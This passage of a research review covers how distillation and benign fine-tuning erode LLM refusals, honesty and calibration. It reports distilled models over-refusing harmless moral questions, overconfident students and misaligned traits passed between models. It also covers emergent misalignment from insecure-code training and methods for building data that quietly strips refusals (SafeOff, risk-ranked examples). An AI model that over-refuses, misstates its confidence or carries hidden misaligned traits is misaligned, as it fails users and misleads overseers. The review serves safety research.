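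Training on full probabilities passed on the most of the trait in both columns. In *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) found a much larger difference in a simpler experiment, where the trait was a known direction in the teacher's activations. Students trained on full probabilities recovered that direction almost exactly from a few hundred examples, while those trained on text fell well short even with tens of thousands.

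These patterns make CTGT's result unsurprising. The teacher and student came from different model families, the student saw only text about finance, and political censorship appears only on certain topics. A broad disposition, such as how to weigh human safety against a business goal, might have transferred in the same experiment, and CTGT's test would not have detected it.

### Could a safe teacher pass on safety?

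Askin and colleagues reversed their main experiment by using a well-behaved teacher and ordinary prompts to retrain students that harmful fine-tuning had corrupted. All three kinds of distillation brought harmful answers down to nearly the original rate. Training on math problems also reduced them, though to a different degree. The well-behaved teacher was more effective than the misaligned ones, since students of the misaligned teachers never became as harmful as their teachers.

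Askin and colleagues suggest that this asymmetry arises because the students had received extensive safety training before the researchers corrupted them. If so, the good teacher mostly restored what the student had already learned. That would help a developer repair a damaged model, but it doesn't show that a model with no safety training could become safe this way.

*Imprinting* offers some evidence that distillation can make models safer than they were before. Its harm-avoiding teacher made all three students significantly more likely to avoid harm. Dang and colleagues' agents also learned caution from a teacher that preferred reversible actions. These students took such actions in 82.7% of tasks, compared with 1.0% for the original model. But deletion was the correct choice in all of those tasks, so the students had learned to be cautious when they shouldn't be. Their training data also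 contained reversible actions, so this may have been ordinary imitation.

The most direct test for refusal would be to reverse König and colleagues' experiment by strengthening the refusal direction in the teacher, having it answer harmless prompts, and measuring whether the student refuses harmful prompts more often. *SafeSteer* made students safer with a similarly strengthened teacher, but it trained them on harmful prompts. If harmless prompts also worked, developers could improve refusals with the data they already use to teach skills. They would need to check for over-refusal, because a teacher that declines harmless requests could pass that behavior on too.

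## Whether honesty and calibration survive

A student can become less truthful while refusing harmful requests as reliably as before. Researchers have tested refusal in dozens of distilled students, using standard sets of harmful requests, but they have studied honesty much less. The closest equivalent for honesty is one audit of four distilled models, which lacked a true baseline. A handful of smaller studies cover calibration (whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy), and there is almost no research on sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

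### A teacher's style without its knowledge

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers, collected mostly from conversations that people had posted online. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the trained models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But accuracy on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, fell after this training, from 17% to 10% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 20% to 15% for the 13-billion-parameter model. ChatGPT scored 31% on the same test.

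The students did learn to sound like ChatGPT. GPT-4 rated 57% of their answers as authoritative in tone before training and 98% afterward, the same as for ChatGPT. When asked about a machine-learning method, the best student gave an overview, a tidy list and a summary, just as ChatGPT did, but its answer was completely wrong. The training also made the students' writing less toxic, so they looked safer even as their factual accuracy fell.

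Some of the lost accuracy may come from a mismatch in format, since the students were trained to chat and the test requires short answers. When Gudibande and colleagues instead trained on about 6,000 short factual questions with ChatGPT's answers, accuracy on Natural Questions rose to 22% and 27%. Distillation can therefore improve truthfulness on the kind of question the training data cover.

The paper also repeats a more general concern that imitating a model with more knowledge teaches a student model to guess. Suppose the teacher has learned an obscure poet's birth year and the student hasn't. Training on the teacher's answer rewards the student for confidently stating a year, and the student may then do the same for other poets whose birth years it hasn't learned.

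### How to measure honesty

*TruthfulQA* (2021) is a widely used test of truthfulness. Its questions cover 38 categories and invite common misconceptions, such as the belief that fortune cookies come from China. A model can fail by repeating a falsehood that was common in its training text.

A calibration test needs a confidence level for each answer, which can be a number the model writes or the probability it gives to its chosen option. The simplest measure is the overconfidence gap, average confidence minus accuracy. Overconfidence on some answers can offset underconfidence on others, so researchers also calculate the expected calibration error. They group answers with similar confidence, find the gap in each group, and average the absolute gaps, weighted by group size.

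Abstention tests mix answerable questions with ones that have no answer or whose answer the model couldn't know. A good model declines the second kind much more often than the first. To test for sycophancy, researchers can ask a question twice, once neutrally and once with a user's mistaken opinion attached, and count how often the model changes its answer to agree with the user.

### Why copied confidence is too high

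Even a perfectly calibrated teacher can produce a badly calibrated student. Suppose a teacher answers 100 questions with 90% confidence and gets 90 right. The student learns to express the same confidence but gets only 60 right.

| | Accuracy | Confidence | Overconfidence gap | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 90% | 90% | 0 points | 0.09 |
| Student with the teacher's confidence | 60% | 90% | 30 points | 0.33 |
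| Student with suitable confidence | 60% | 60% | 0 points | 0.24 |

The Brier score is the average of (confidence − result)², where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. For the overconfident student it is 0.6 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.33. Lowering its confidence to 60% would improve the score to 0.24, even if it got no more answers right. The student needs to learn how often *it* is right, and the teacher's answers don't contain that information. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) warns that the standard logit-based objective transfers accuracy but not necessarily calibration.

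Real teachers are often overconfident before distillation. In *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026), the teacher averaged 74.5% confidence on multiple-choice questions but only 44.7% accuracy. After logit-based distillation, the student had 48% confidence and 26.6% accuracy. The gap between confidence and accuracy was about 30 points for the teacher and about 21 for the student, but the student was right only about 55% as often as its confidence implied.

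Training a small classifier on the teacher's internal activations and using the classifier's probabilities as the student's target gave a better result. The new student had 35.5% confidence and 29.4% accuracy, a gap of about 6 points. So the teacher's activations contained a better estimate of its uncertainty than its output did, and the student could learn from that estimate.

The problem may be worse for agents, because small mistakes add up over a long task and lead the student into situations that the teacher would have avoided or handled better. A method that estimates confidence well for the teacher would then give estimates that are too high for the student. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes this risk but concludes that whether calibration transfers to small student agents "remains largely untested."

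### When the teacher has seen the answer

Like OPSA, some on-policy methods use a copy of the student as the teacher, but they give the teacher extra help, such as a worked solution. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compares this to an open-book exam. The student learns to copy the teacher's certainty, even though it doesn't see the solution.

Let μ be the student's chance of answering correctly on its own, and μ_T the teacher's chance with help. If the help is useful, then on average

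μ_T − μ > 0

A student that learns to report μ_T as its confidence will be overconfident by this difference.

Zhang and colleagues at Salesforce tested two methods of this kind on Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B, using science questions and tasks that require software tools. On the science questions, one method raised Qwen's accuracy from 31% to 49% and its average confidence from 90% to 97%. Confidence went up in all eight combinations of model, task and method.

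The gap between confidence and accuracy narrowed in all eight cases after on-policy distillation, although the paper concludes that the method traps models in severe overconfidence. The models were already severely overconfident before training. Qwen's gap on the science questions fell from 59 to 48 points because its accuracy rose more than its confidence. The calibration error therefore improved, but users still get almost no warning of mistakes from a model that is 97% confident and wrong half the time.

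To fix this, the researchers have the model answer each training question several times without help, then replace the teacher's stated confidence with the share of those answers that were right. This left gaps of 1 to 12 points for Qwen and 8 to 23 for Olmo. Accuracy was at least as high as with ordinary distillation, or at most half a point lower. The method works best when a program can check the answers, as in mathematics.

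### Teachers that prefer wrong answers

On-policy distillation also relies on the teacher to score good answers higher than bad ones. In *Distillation Traps and Guards*, Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026) had two small models answer each question 16 times, then compared the likelihoods the teachers gave to the right and wrong answers. On mathematics questions, the teachers gave the wrong answer a higher likelihood in 22% to 39% of cases. On SuperGPQA, a set of difficult knowledge questions, the Qwen teachers did so in 60% to 66% of cases, and the largest teacher did so most often.

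SuperGPQA is hard for these teachers too. The eight-billion-parameter Qwen answered only 32% of its questions correctly, so, unsurprisingly, it often scored a wrong answer higher than the right one. The comparison also adds up a score over every token, which may favor short answers, right or wrong. Still, the result suggests that a developer should check a teacher's accuracy on a subject before using that teacher to score a student.

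To study how distillation fails, the researchers created teachers that were bad to learn from. They rewarded each teacher for reaching correct answers through responses that a small model would be unlikely to produce. The altered Qwen teacher correctly answered 68% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, slightly more than before. Distilling from it lowered the student's accuracy from 30% to 12%, whereas ordinary on-policy distillation had raised it to 46%.

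The failing students often made fluent, confident statements that were false, especially on factual questions. On reasoning problems, they sometimes reached the right answer, kept checking it and then changed it to a wrong one. Given the same partial answers to continue, the teachers kept the right answer 89% to 95% of the time.

Zhan and colleagues suspect that the confident errors originate in reinforcement learning, which rewards a teacher for right answers but may give it no credit for admitting uncertainty, so the teacher learns to guess. The student then copies the guessing without the knowledge that makes the teacher's guesses good. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it, and they inferred overconfidence from the students' answers instead of measuring confidence. Since the teachers had been sabotaged, the experiment also provides little evidence of how often ordinary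 distillation causes such errors.

### Questions about events after training

*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of turning a chat model into a reasoning model. The distilled models were four of the DeepSeek-R1 students discussed earlier, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The models were tested on questions about news from late 2025, after all their training data ended, and about news from 2023, which they could have learned about. This table shows how often each group of models declined to answer, and how often it refused harmless moral questions.

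| Training | 2023 news | 2025 news | Difference | Harmless moral questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat training | 12.4% | 24.5% | 12.1 points | 0.5% |
| Fine-tuning on reasoning | 73.6% | 77.4% | 3.8 points | 82.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.0% | 16.7% | 9.7 points | 15.8% |
| Distillation | 5.0% | 8.2% | 3.1 points | 32.0% |

The distilled models declined only 8.2% of questions about events they couldn't have known about, and barely distinguished these from the 2023 questions. The models fine-tuned on reasoning look much more cautious, but they also declined most of the 2023 questions, so they weren't recognizing the limits of their knowledge either.

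The clearest case is the 14-billion-parameter student. The percentages are consistent with the chat version declining 56 of 230 questions about 2025 and the student declining one. Yet the share of responses containing the right answer rose only from 20% for the chat version to 23% for the student. The share that neither declined nor contained the right answer rose from 56% to 77%. For the Llama student, that share rose from 48% to 76%.

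The test has weaknesses. Its prompt allows only an exact answer, which discourages abstaining. Some questions are also guessable, such as one about which illness a new virus variant and low vaccination rates could make more severe. And, as with the China Unicom audit, the chat versions aren't a true baseline. The results show that these students are worse at abstaining than the chat models a user might choose instead, but they don't show that distillation removed an ability the students once had.

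### Refusing the wrong questions

The same distilled models refused many questions they should have answered. They declined 32.0% of moral questions such as whether it was wrong to tell a scared little brother that the dentist would hurt, compared with 0.5% for the chat models. On a set of harmful requests, the share that the models handled safely fell from 80% to 20%. A count of refusals alone would miss the problem, because the distilled models refused more of the moral questions but fewer of the harmful requests.

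The results on moral questions are less reliable than they look. The original Llama chose correctly between "wrong" and "not wrong" in 26% of cases, below the 50% expected from guessing, so there may be a problem with the scoring. Average accuracy on these questions fell by less than a point, from 53.4% to 52.5%, when the four distilled models are compared with their own chat versions. Kini and colleagues report a larger drop, from 59.1%, because their chat average includes a Qwen model with no distilled counterpart.

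The distilled models leaked less private information than the chat models. The researchers gave each model personal details about several people, such as email addresses and credit card numbers, then asked for one of those details. After three examples of refusing such a request, the distilled models leaked the information 5% of the time, compared with 22% for the chat models. After three examples of complying, the rates were 50% and 97%.

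This may not mean that the students had learned to protect private information. After the examples of complying, the 1.5-billion-parameter student leaked in 40% of cases and refused in only 7%. In the remaining half or so, it did neither, perhaps because it failed to produce a usable answer.

### Models that stop admitting ignorance

Fine-tuning on harmless questions can also make a model less likely to abstain when it should. *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama-3.1-8B began inventing answers to unanswerable questions after fine-tuning on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions. The model recovered much of its honesty after just 60 training steps on examples of honest answers.

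The quick recovery suggests that the model still had the relevant information. To check, Shi and colleagues, at Beihang University, trained simple classifiers to tell from the model's activations whether a question was answerable. The classifiers worked well on the fine-tuned model, even when trained on the original. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning leaves a model aware of its ignorance but less able to express it. However, the unanswerable questions in this test have false premises, so the classifiers may be detecting that a question is odd rather than whether the model knows the answer.

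Their repair finds the neurons that matter most for honesty and least for the new task, restores their original weights, and adjusts them to work with the rest of the model. On average, it recovered 33% of the lost honesty across four question-answering tasks and five model families. In the HotpotQA experiment, task accuracy fell only from 30.7% to 30.3%.

The results also show why tests should include answerable questions. The paper's main score, F1, combines the share of unanswerable questions a model declines with the share of its refusals that are correct. If half the questions are unanswerable, a model that declines everything gets an F1 of 67%. One other method scored almost exactly 67% on a test where it declined unanswerable questions only 2 percentage points more often than answerable ones. On the same test, the new repair raised F1 from 57% to 68%, but the difference between the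 model's two refusal rates shrank from 23 to 18 points. The repair did better on the other four tests, where the difference grew by 9 to 22 points.

### Repairing a distilled model

Someone who downloads a distilled model usually can't repeat the distillation with better data, because the developer hasn't released the original data. In *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models*, Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026) propose a repair that doesn't need the original data. They use pairs of good and bad answers to make a single update to the model, which balances favoring the good answers against keeping the model's parameters and its predictions on ordinary text close to what they were.

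The measure of success was the log-odds, a logarithmic score for how likely a model is to give bad answers rather than good ones. This score improved by 5.3% to 8.6% on moral statements and by 1.6% to 6.1% on questions from *TruthfulQA*. The student models became at most 1.6% worse at predicting text.

The gains in truthfulness are modest. For the largest student, the score fell from 5.25 to 4.93 at best. If zero means no preference, as it normally does for log-odds, the repaired model still strongly preferred false answers. The students had at most 1.2 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, and came from the old GPT-2 family and an early generation of Qwen. The researchers didn't test whether the answers the students wrote became more truthful.

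Shubham and colleagues report no scores for the teachers either, so it isn't clear that distillation caused the weaknesses they repaired. The method may still be useful, but the experiment is better evidence that small models can improve slightly than that distillation made them less honest.

### Sycophancy

Benign fine-tuning can make a model more sycophantic. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that five models, from an eight-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o, became less reliable and more sycophantic after they were fine-tuned to sound warmer. A company that wants a friendlier chatbot might well do the same without checking whether the model has started agreeing with customers' mistakes.

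Kini and colleagues' test of stereotyping comes closest to measuring sycophancy in distilled students. In the test, a user expresses a view such as "Rich people are smelly" and asks whether the model agrees. Under neutral instructions, the smallest student gave stereotyped responses 39% of the time, compared with 16% for its chat version. The three larger students gave them between 0% and 2% of the time. The test can't separate sycophancy from prejudice, because a model might agree with the statement whoever made it.

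### Who wrote the training answers

Fine-tuning can also make a model more honest. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen models that censor topics sensitive in China on several datasets meant to encourage honesty. The control was Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions with answers from an OpenAI model. Training on Alpaca also led to high honesty scores, but training on a version with answers from DeepSeek left the models about as honest as before. The researchers suggest that the original answers may have passed on different values, much as the teacher models in the previous section passed on traits through unrelated text.

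## Experiments on fine-tuning with harmless data

Fine-tuning a chat model on harmless data can unintentionally weaken its refusals, as *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* showed in 2023. Later experiments found the same effect in many newer models, but also found datasets and training settings that do almost no damage.

### The founding result

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* reports experiments on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat, both of which had already received extensive safety training. Both models were fine-tuned on Alpaca and Dolly, two collections of everyday instructions, and Llama was also fine-tuned on LLaVA-Instruct, which contains instructions about images. Each model went through the data once, and Llama's training followed Meta's recommended settings.

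The test used 330 requests covering 11 kinds of use that Meta or OpenAI prohibits. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and this table shows the share of answers that scored 5.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before | GPT-3.5 Turbo, after | Llama-2-7B, before | Llama-2-7B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 12.1% |
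| LLaVA-Instruct | – | – | 0.0% | 18.8% |

The same model has different starting rates because each dataset came with its own standing instructions, which the researchers also used in the test.

Harmless data did much less damage than harmful data. Training on just 100 openly harmful examples raised the rate of harmful responses to 92% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 80% for Llama. After training on any of the harmless datasets, both models became especially willing to help with malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning.

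Adding refusals to the training data helped only partly. GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate was 31.8% after fine-tuning on Alpaca alone, 21.8% with 250 safety examples mixed in, and 22.1% with 1,000.

### Instructions do more damage than narrow tasks

Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest follow-up, *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, using five datasets. Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca contain varied instructions, though Code-Alpaca's are all programming requests. GSM8K and MedQA each cover a single task, school math problems and medical exam questions respectively.

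Compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of the 138 versions. That share is a poor guide to how often users have this problem, because it depends on the researchers' mix of datasets. The results for each dataset are more informative, and this table shows them for the seven main models, each trained with LoRA three times per dataset.

| Training data | Versions with a rise of 10 points or more | Median rise |
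|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 21 of 21 | 22 points |
| Dolly | 18 of 21 | 22 points |
| Code-Alpaca | 15 of 21 | 15 points |
| GSM8K | 3 of 21 | within a few points of zero |
| MedQA | 0 of 21 | within a few points of zero |

The 2023 result holds up well for collections of instructions, but not for harmless data in general. In some models, training on a narrow task seems to have improved safety. Qwen3-32B complied with 2.1% of harmful requests before training and 0.3% to 1.0% after training on math or medical questions, although the difference is only a few requests.

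Fine-tuning on math data can still make a model less safe, though. The three GSM8K-trained versions with a large rise in compliance were all of OLMo-2-13B, with increases of 23 to 35 points. Training on GSM8K also made Llama-2 less safe in two studies from 2024, and Shang and colleagues' models became less safe after similar training. Developers with narrow data can reasonably expect less damage, but they still need to test for it.

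### Which examples do the damage

A dataset may contain some examples that are much riskier than others. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, looked for them by comparing harmless examples with harmful ones. One of their methods uses gradients, which describe how training on an example would change the model's weights. The score for an example z is

score(z) = g(z)·g_harm − g(z)·g_safe

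where g(z) is the example's gradient, g_harm is the average gradient for ten harmful requests with harmful answers, and g_safe is the average for the same requests with safe answers. A high score means that training on the harmless example would change the model in much the same way as training on harmful ones. A simpler method compares the model's activations on each example with its activations on harmful examples.

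They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, which had complied with none of the 520 requests in AdvBench, on 100 examples at a time:

| The 100 examples | Harmful compliance, Alpaca | Harmful compliance, Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 13.0% | 8.2% |
| Most similar to harmful data, by gradient | 66.5% | 53.3% |
| Most similar to harmful data, by activations | 71.0% | 31.8% |
| Least similar to harmful data, by gradient | 3.8% | 17.5% |

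Fine-tuning on the riskiest examples in Alpaca raised harmful compliance as much as fine-tuning on 100 openly harmful examples, which produced a rate of 65.8%. Many of the riskiest examples were lists or math problems. To test whether the format mattered, He and colleagues rewrote the answers in 100 random examples as lists, and harmful compliance rose from 13.0% to 55.5%. They suggest that learning to begin answers with "1." makes a model less likely to begin with "I'm sorry".

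Removing such examples may not be enough to prevent the damage. In a later study, *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that random, high-scoring and low-scoring examples all did comparable damage. Some of their models went from complying with almost no harmful requests to complying with up to 85.7% after training on 100 harmless examples. However, the researchers had done the models' safety training themselves, and it may be easier to undo than a large developer's.

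Filtering may also remove the examples that improve the model most. When He and colleagues trained on the 100 least risky GSM8K examples, harmful compliance was 19.4%, compared with 41.0% for random ones. The math score rose from 18.4% in the original model to 19.2% with the safer examples and 21.0% with the random ones, so the safer examples produced less than a third of the improvement. He and colleagues describe the two trained models' scores as similar, and all these differences in math scores are small enough to be due to chance.

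### Scoring the risk of every example

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, tried to rank a whole dataset by risk instead of only finding its extremes. They first trained one copy of the model on unsafe answers and another to prefer safe ones. The changes in the two copies' weights gave them a "danger" direction and a "safety" direction. They then calculated how a single training step on each harmless example would change the weights. The risk score is

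score(z) = Σ_m (u_m·d_m − u_m·s_m)

where m runs over the weight matrices that LoRA changes, u_m is the change that the example would cause, and d_m and s_m are the danger and safety directions. All three are scaled to length 1, because otherwise examples with short answers get misleadingly high scores.

To test the scores, the researchers formed five groups of 1,000 examples, from the highest-ranked to the lowest, and trained a separate model on each. These are the harmful-compliance rates for Dolly:

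| Model | Riskiest group | Second | Third | Fourth | Safest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 71.3% | 29.5% | 10.2% | 7.3% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.8% | 57.3% | 37.5% | 5.3% | 4.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | 45.3% | 14.7% | 5.5% | 2.5% | 0.4% |

The rates fell steadily from group to group in 10 of 12 tests, which used two versions of the danger direction. The gradient method from He et al. did much worse. For Qwen3-8B on Dolly, the group it ranked riskiest had a rate of 3.5%, while the group it ranked safest had a rate of 15.6%. Scores from Qwen3-8B also ranked the groups correctly for the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions, so a developer could score data on a small model before training a larger one.

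Ranking the examples with an existing reward model, which rates the safety of a text directly, was simpler and worked almost as well for finding the worst data. The average gap between the riskiest and safest groups was 44 points, compared with 50 for the new method. The reward model was poor at ranking the groups in between, but a developer who only wants to discard the riskiest fifth may not need to train a harmful copy of the model.

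### Harmless questions that sound dangerous

*Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) argues that the risk in harmless data comes from questions that the model would wrongly refuse. If the training data give helpful answers to these questions, the model learns to stop refusing, and this can carry over to requests that it should refuse.

The researchers first inserted alarming keywords into ordinary questions and kept the original answers. When they scattered four keywords through each question, Llama-3.1-8B refused 91% of the questions before training. After training, 69% of its answers to AdvBench's harmful requests contained no refusal phrase. When they put the same keywords at the end of each question, the model refused 94% before training, but only 5% of its AdvBench answers after training contained no refusal phrase. The researchers think the model learned to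 ignore words in a fixed position, which let it answer the training questions without becoming less inclined to refuse in general.

An automated search then rewrote each question so that the model was more likely to refuse it, producing a dataset called SafeOff. For example, a question about viruses and worms became one about "two malicious computer programs". The answers stayed the same, and a safety classifier flagged none of the examples. Three small models trained on SafeOff scored between 2.1 and 2.8 for harmfulness on AdvBench, on a scale where 1 is a clear refusal and 5 is explicit harmful help. Training on the original questions gave scores of 1.0 to 1.1, and training on openly harmful data gave 4.6 to 4.7.

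Nobody would produce SafeOff by accident, but some real datasets may resemble it. A computer security company's support questions could be full of words like "exploit" and "attack", and the answers would all be helpful. The effect on refusals would depend heavily on the proportion of such questions. When SafeOff examples made up half of a dataset of 1,000, 15% of the model's answers to harmful requests contained no refusal phrase. That rose to 72% when they made up 90% of the dataset, and to 94% when they made up all of it.

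The researchers also tried to confirm that the helpful answers were responsible by pairing the SafeOff questions with refusals instead. One model then refused everything and another refused two-thirds of ordinary questions, so the test was inconclusive.

### The prompt template

A fine-tuned model can be safe in one prompt format and unsafe in another, as the distillation experiments with chat templates also showed. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K with and without Meta's safety prompt, a standing instruction to be helpful but safe. They then tested each version with and without the prompt on DirectHarm4, a set of 400 harmful requests.

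| Safety prompt in training | Safety prompt in use | Harmful compliance | Math accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not fine-tuned | No | 2.8% | 20.3% |
| Not fine-tuned | Yes | 0.0% | 6.5% |
| No | No | 11.0% | 33.4% |
| Yes | Yes | 18.1% | 33.5% |
| Yes | No | 6.8% | 31.6% |
| No | Yes | 1.1% | 30.0% |

Including the safety prompt in both training and use was the least safe combination, though a careful developer might well choose it. Lyu and colleagues recommend leaving the prompt out of training and adding it when the model is used. This kept harmful compliance at 1.1% and lowered math accuracy by about three points.

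The method takes little effort and is worth trying, but it has limits. With the safety prompt in place, an automated search for text that defeats refusals succeeded 2% of the time before fine-tuning and 15% after, even with the recommended method. Like the plain format in the distillation experiments, the method protects a model only when the deployer controls the prompt.

### Are poor training settings to blame?

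Some researchers attribute much of the damage to overly aggressive training, and there is good evidence that training settings affect safety. In the 2023 experiments, higher learning rates and smaller batches (fewer examples per training step) generally made Llama-2 less safe. More passes through Alpaca didn't necessarily make it less safe, possibly because the model overfitted and became worse at answering requests, including harmful ones.

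Experiments with Llama-3.1-8B have produced very different results. Cao and colleagues trained it on 1,600 Alpaca examples with a learning rate of 0.0002, and every version trained on instructions complied with at least 34% of harmful requests. *Safety Offset Learning* used 1,000 examples from a cleaned version of Alpaca, half the learning rate and a smaller LoRA correction. Its model's average harmfulness on AdvBench was 1.13 out of 5, compared with 1.01 before training. The data and tests also differed, so the learning rate may not be the main reason for the gap, but the results show that accidental damage isn't inevitable.

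However, poor settings can't explain all of the loss of safety. The 2023 experiments used Meta's recommended settings for Llama-2, and harmful responses still rose. Cao and colleagues used the same LoRA settings for every dataset, yet instruction datasets reduced safety far more than narrow tasks did. Gentle settings will probably reduce the risk, but the data can still cause a large loss of safety.

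Stopping fine-tuning early only partly prevents the loss of safety. In Cao and colleagues' runs that ended with weakened refusals, harmful compliance had typically risen 9 points by step 25 of 200, out of a final rise of 22 points. Training on more data can also weaken safety further. Wang and colleagues at Northeastern University in China trained Qwen3-8B on sets of 3,000 to 50,000 Alpaca examples. Its score on a safety scale, where higher is safer, fell from 3.8 with the smallest set to −0.3 with the largest.

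Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026), in *TAMPERBENCH*, tried 40 training configurations for each kind of fine-tuning and kept the one that made the model most harmful without reducing its general knowledge too much. For Llama-3-8B, harmless data produced an average harmfulness of 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1, while deliberate attacks produced 0.85. The 0.35 is probably a pessimistic estimate of accidental harm, because an ordinary user doesn't search for the most harmful settings.

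### LoRA and full fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning weakened refusals more than LoRA did in Cao and colleagues' experiments. On the three instruction datasets, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 34% to 59% of harmful requests after LoRA and 54% to 84% after full fine-tuning. Qwen3-8B complied with 23% to 34% after LoRA and 41% to 71% after full fine-tuning.

But the result was reversed in the risk-scoring experiments. When the Northeastern researchers trained all of Qwen3-8B's weights on their riskiest examples, the model complied with only 11% of harmful requests, compared with 41% to 71% after LoRA. Their learning rate for full fine-tuning was one-tenth of their LoRA rate, while Cao and colleagues used a rate four times higher for full fine-tuning than the Northeastern researchers did. Full fine-tuning needs a lower learning rate than LoRA, so it is difficult to compare them fairly, and the choice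 of rate may matter more than the choice of method.

Guo and colleagues at Indiana University found that LoRA reduced the damage from fine-tuning on small datasets, but became less protective as the dataset grew. A user with a few hundred examples therefore has some reason to prefer LoRA, but it may not keep the model safe.

### Model family and size

The model's family made a large difference. After the same LoRA training on instructions, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 34% to 59% of harmful requests, while Qwen3-8B, a model of the same size, complied with 23% to 34%. Before training, Llama had complied with only 0.7% and Qwen with 3.1%, so a low starting rate is a poor guide to how well a model's refusals will survive fine-tuning.

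Larger models sometimes did better. The highest rate among the LoRA versions was 34% for Qwen3-8B, 36% for Qwen3-14B and 22% for Qwen3-32B. But in He and colleagues' experiments, after training on 100 random Alpaca examples, the rate was 29% for the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 and 13% for the 7-billion-parameter version. SafeOff did about as much damage to a 3-billion-parameter Llama as to an 8-billion-parameter one.

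The Qwen results also provide evidence on whether a distilled model's safety is unusually fragile. Alibaba trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B for chat by distilling larger Qwen3 models, but trained Qwen3-32B directly with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Safety held up best in Qwen3-32B, which could be due to its size or its training. But safety held up better in Qwen3-8B than in Llama-3.1-8B, which wasn't distilled in this way, so distilled safety training is not always weaker.

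The random seed also affects safety scores. Cao and colleagues' three runs with the same model and data typically differed by 5 points and sometimes by as much as 26. A developer who gets a good safety score from one fine-tuning run could get a much worse one from the next.

### Narrow data with a hidden flaw

Some training data look harmless but contain bad answers. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to write code with security holes without telling the user. The models then gave malicious advice in conversations unrelated to code. This didn't happen when the user in the training data asked for insecure code for a computer security class. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reproduced the effect with bad medical, financial and sports advice, in models as small as half a billion parameters.

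This is different from the damage caused by fine-tuning on Alpaca and Dolly, because here the answers themselves are harmful, even if a moderation filter might miss them. It could still happen by accident, for example to a company that trains a model on unchecked medical advice from a forum. Checking whether the answers are correct would be sensible, but it wouldn't prevent the loss of refusals caused by training on good answers.

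### Lost refusals and real harm

A model that stops refusing doesn't necessarily give dangerous answers. After training on SafeOff, a 3-billion-parameter Llama used no refusal phrase in 94% of its answers to harmful requests, but its average harmfulness score was only 2.5 out of 5. He and colleagues found a similar difference for their most damaging Alpaca examples, where the attack success rate was 95% when measured by a search for refusal phrases and 71% when measured by a judge that read the answers.

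Even a good judge may count fairly trivial help as compliance. Cao and colleagues' judges agreed on 98.7% of answers after LoRA, but their definition of compliance includes partial help with disclaimers. It covered a list of tools for collecting email addresses from websites and, from the same model, a bank robbery plan that began by advising the user to research the bank's security measures.

The choice of test can also hide a loss of refusals. When Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned and tested Llama-2 without the safety prompt, it complied with 0.3% of the requests in AdvBench and 11.0% of those in DirectHarm4. DirectHarm4 concentrates on four categories in which fine-tuned models tend to fail, so it measures a model's weak spots more than its average behavior.

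Training can also damage the abilities that would make a model dangerous. When Hossain and colleagues selected settings purely for harmfulness, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on a broad knowledge test fell from 59% to 18% in one case. The model answered harmful requests, but its answers would have been much less useful to a criminal. Ordinary fine-tuning usually does less damage. In Guo and colleagues' study, training on 100 harmless examples reduced accuracy on science questions by only about 10%, so most of the model's knowledge was still available to someone with a harmful request.

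None of these experiments tested whether people could do more harm with the fine-tuned model than with a search engine or another open model. They are good evidence that fine-tuning weakens safeguards, but much weaker evidence that it makes the world more dangerous. Weakened safeguards are still a serious problem for many deployers. A company that offers a tutoring chatbot to high school students doesn't want it to explain how to commit fraud, even if the explanation is easy to find elsewhere.

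### How to read a result table

This table gives some of Cao and colleagues' harmful-compliance rates, measured on 288 harmful requests. Each range covers several datasets and random seeds.

| Model | Before | Instructions, LoRA | Narrow tasks, LoRA | Instructions, full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7% | 34.0–59.0% | 0.3–1.4% | 53.5–84.4% |
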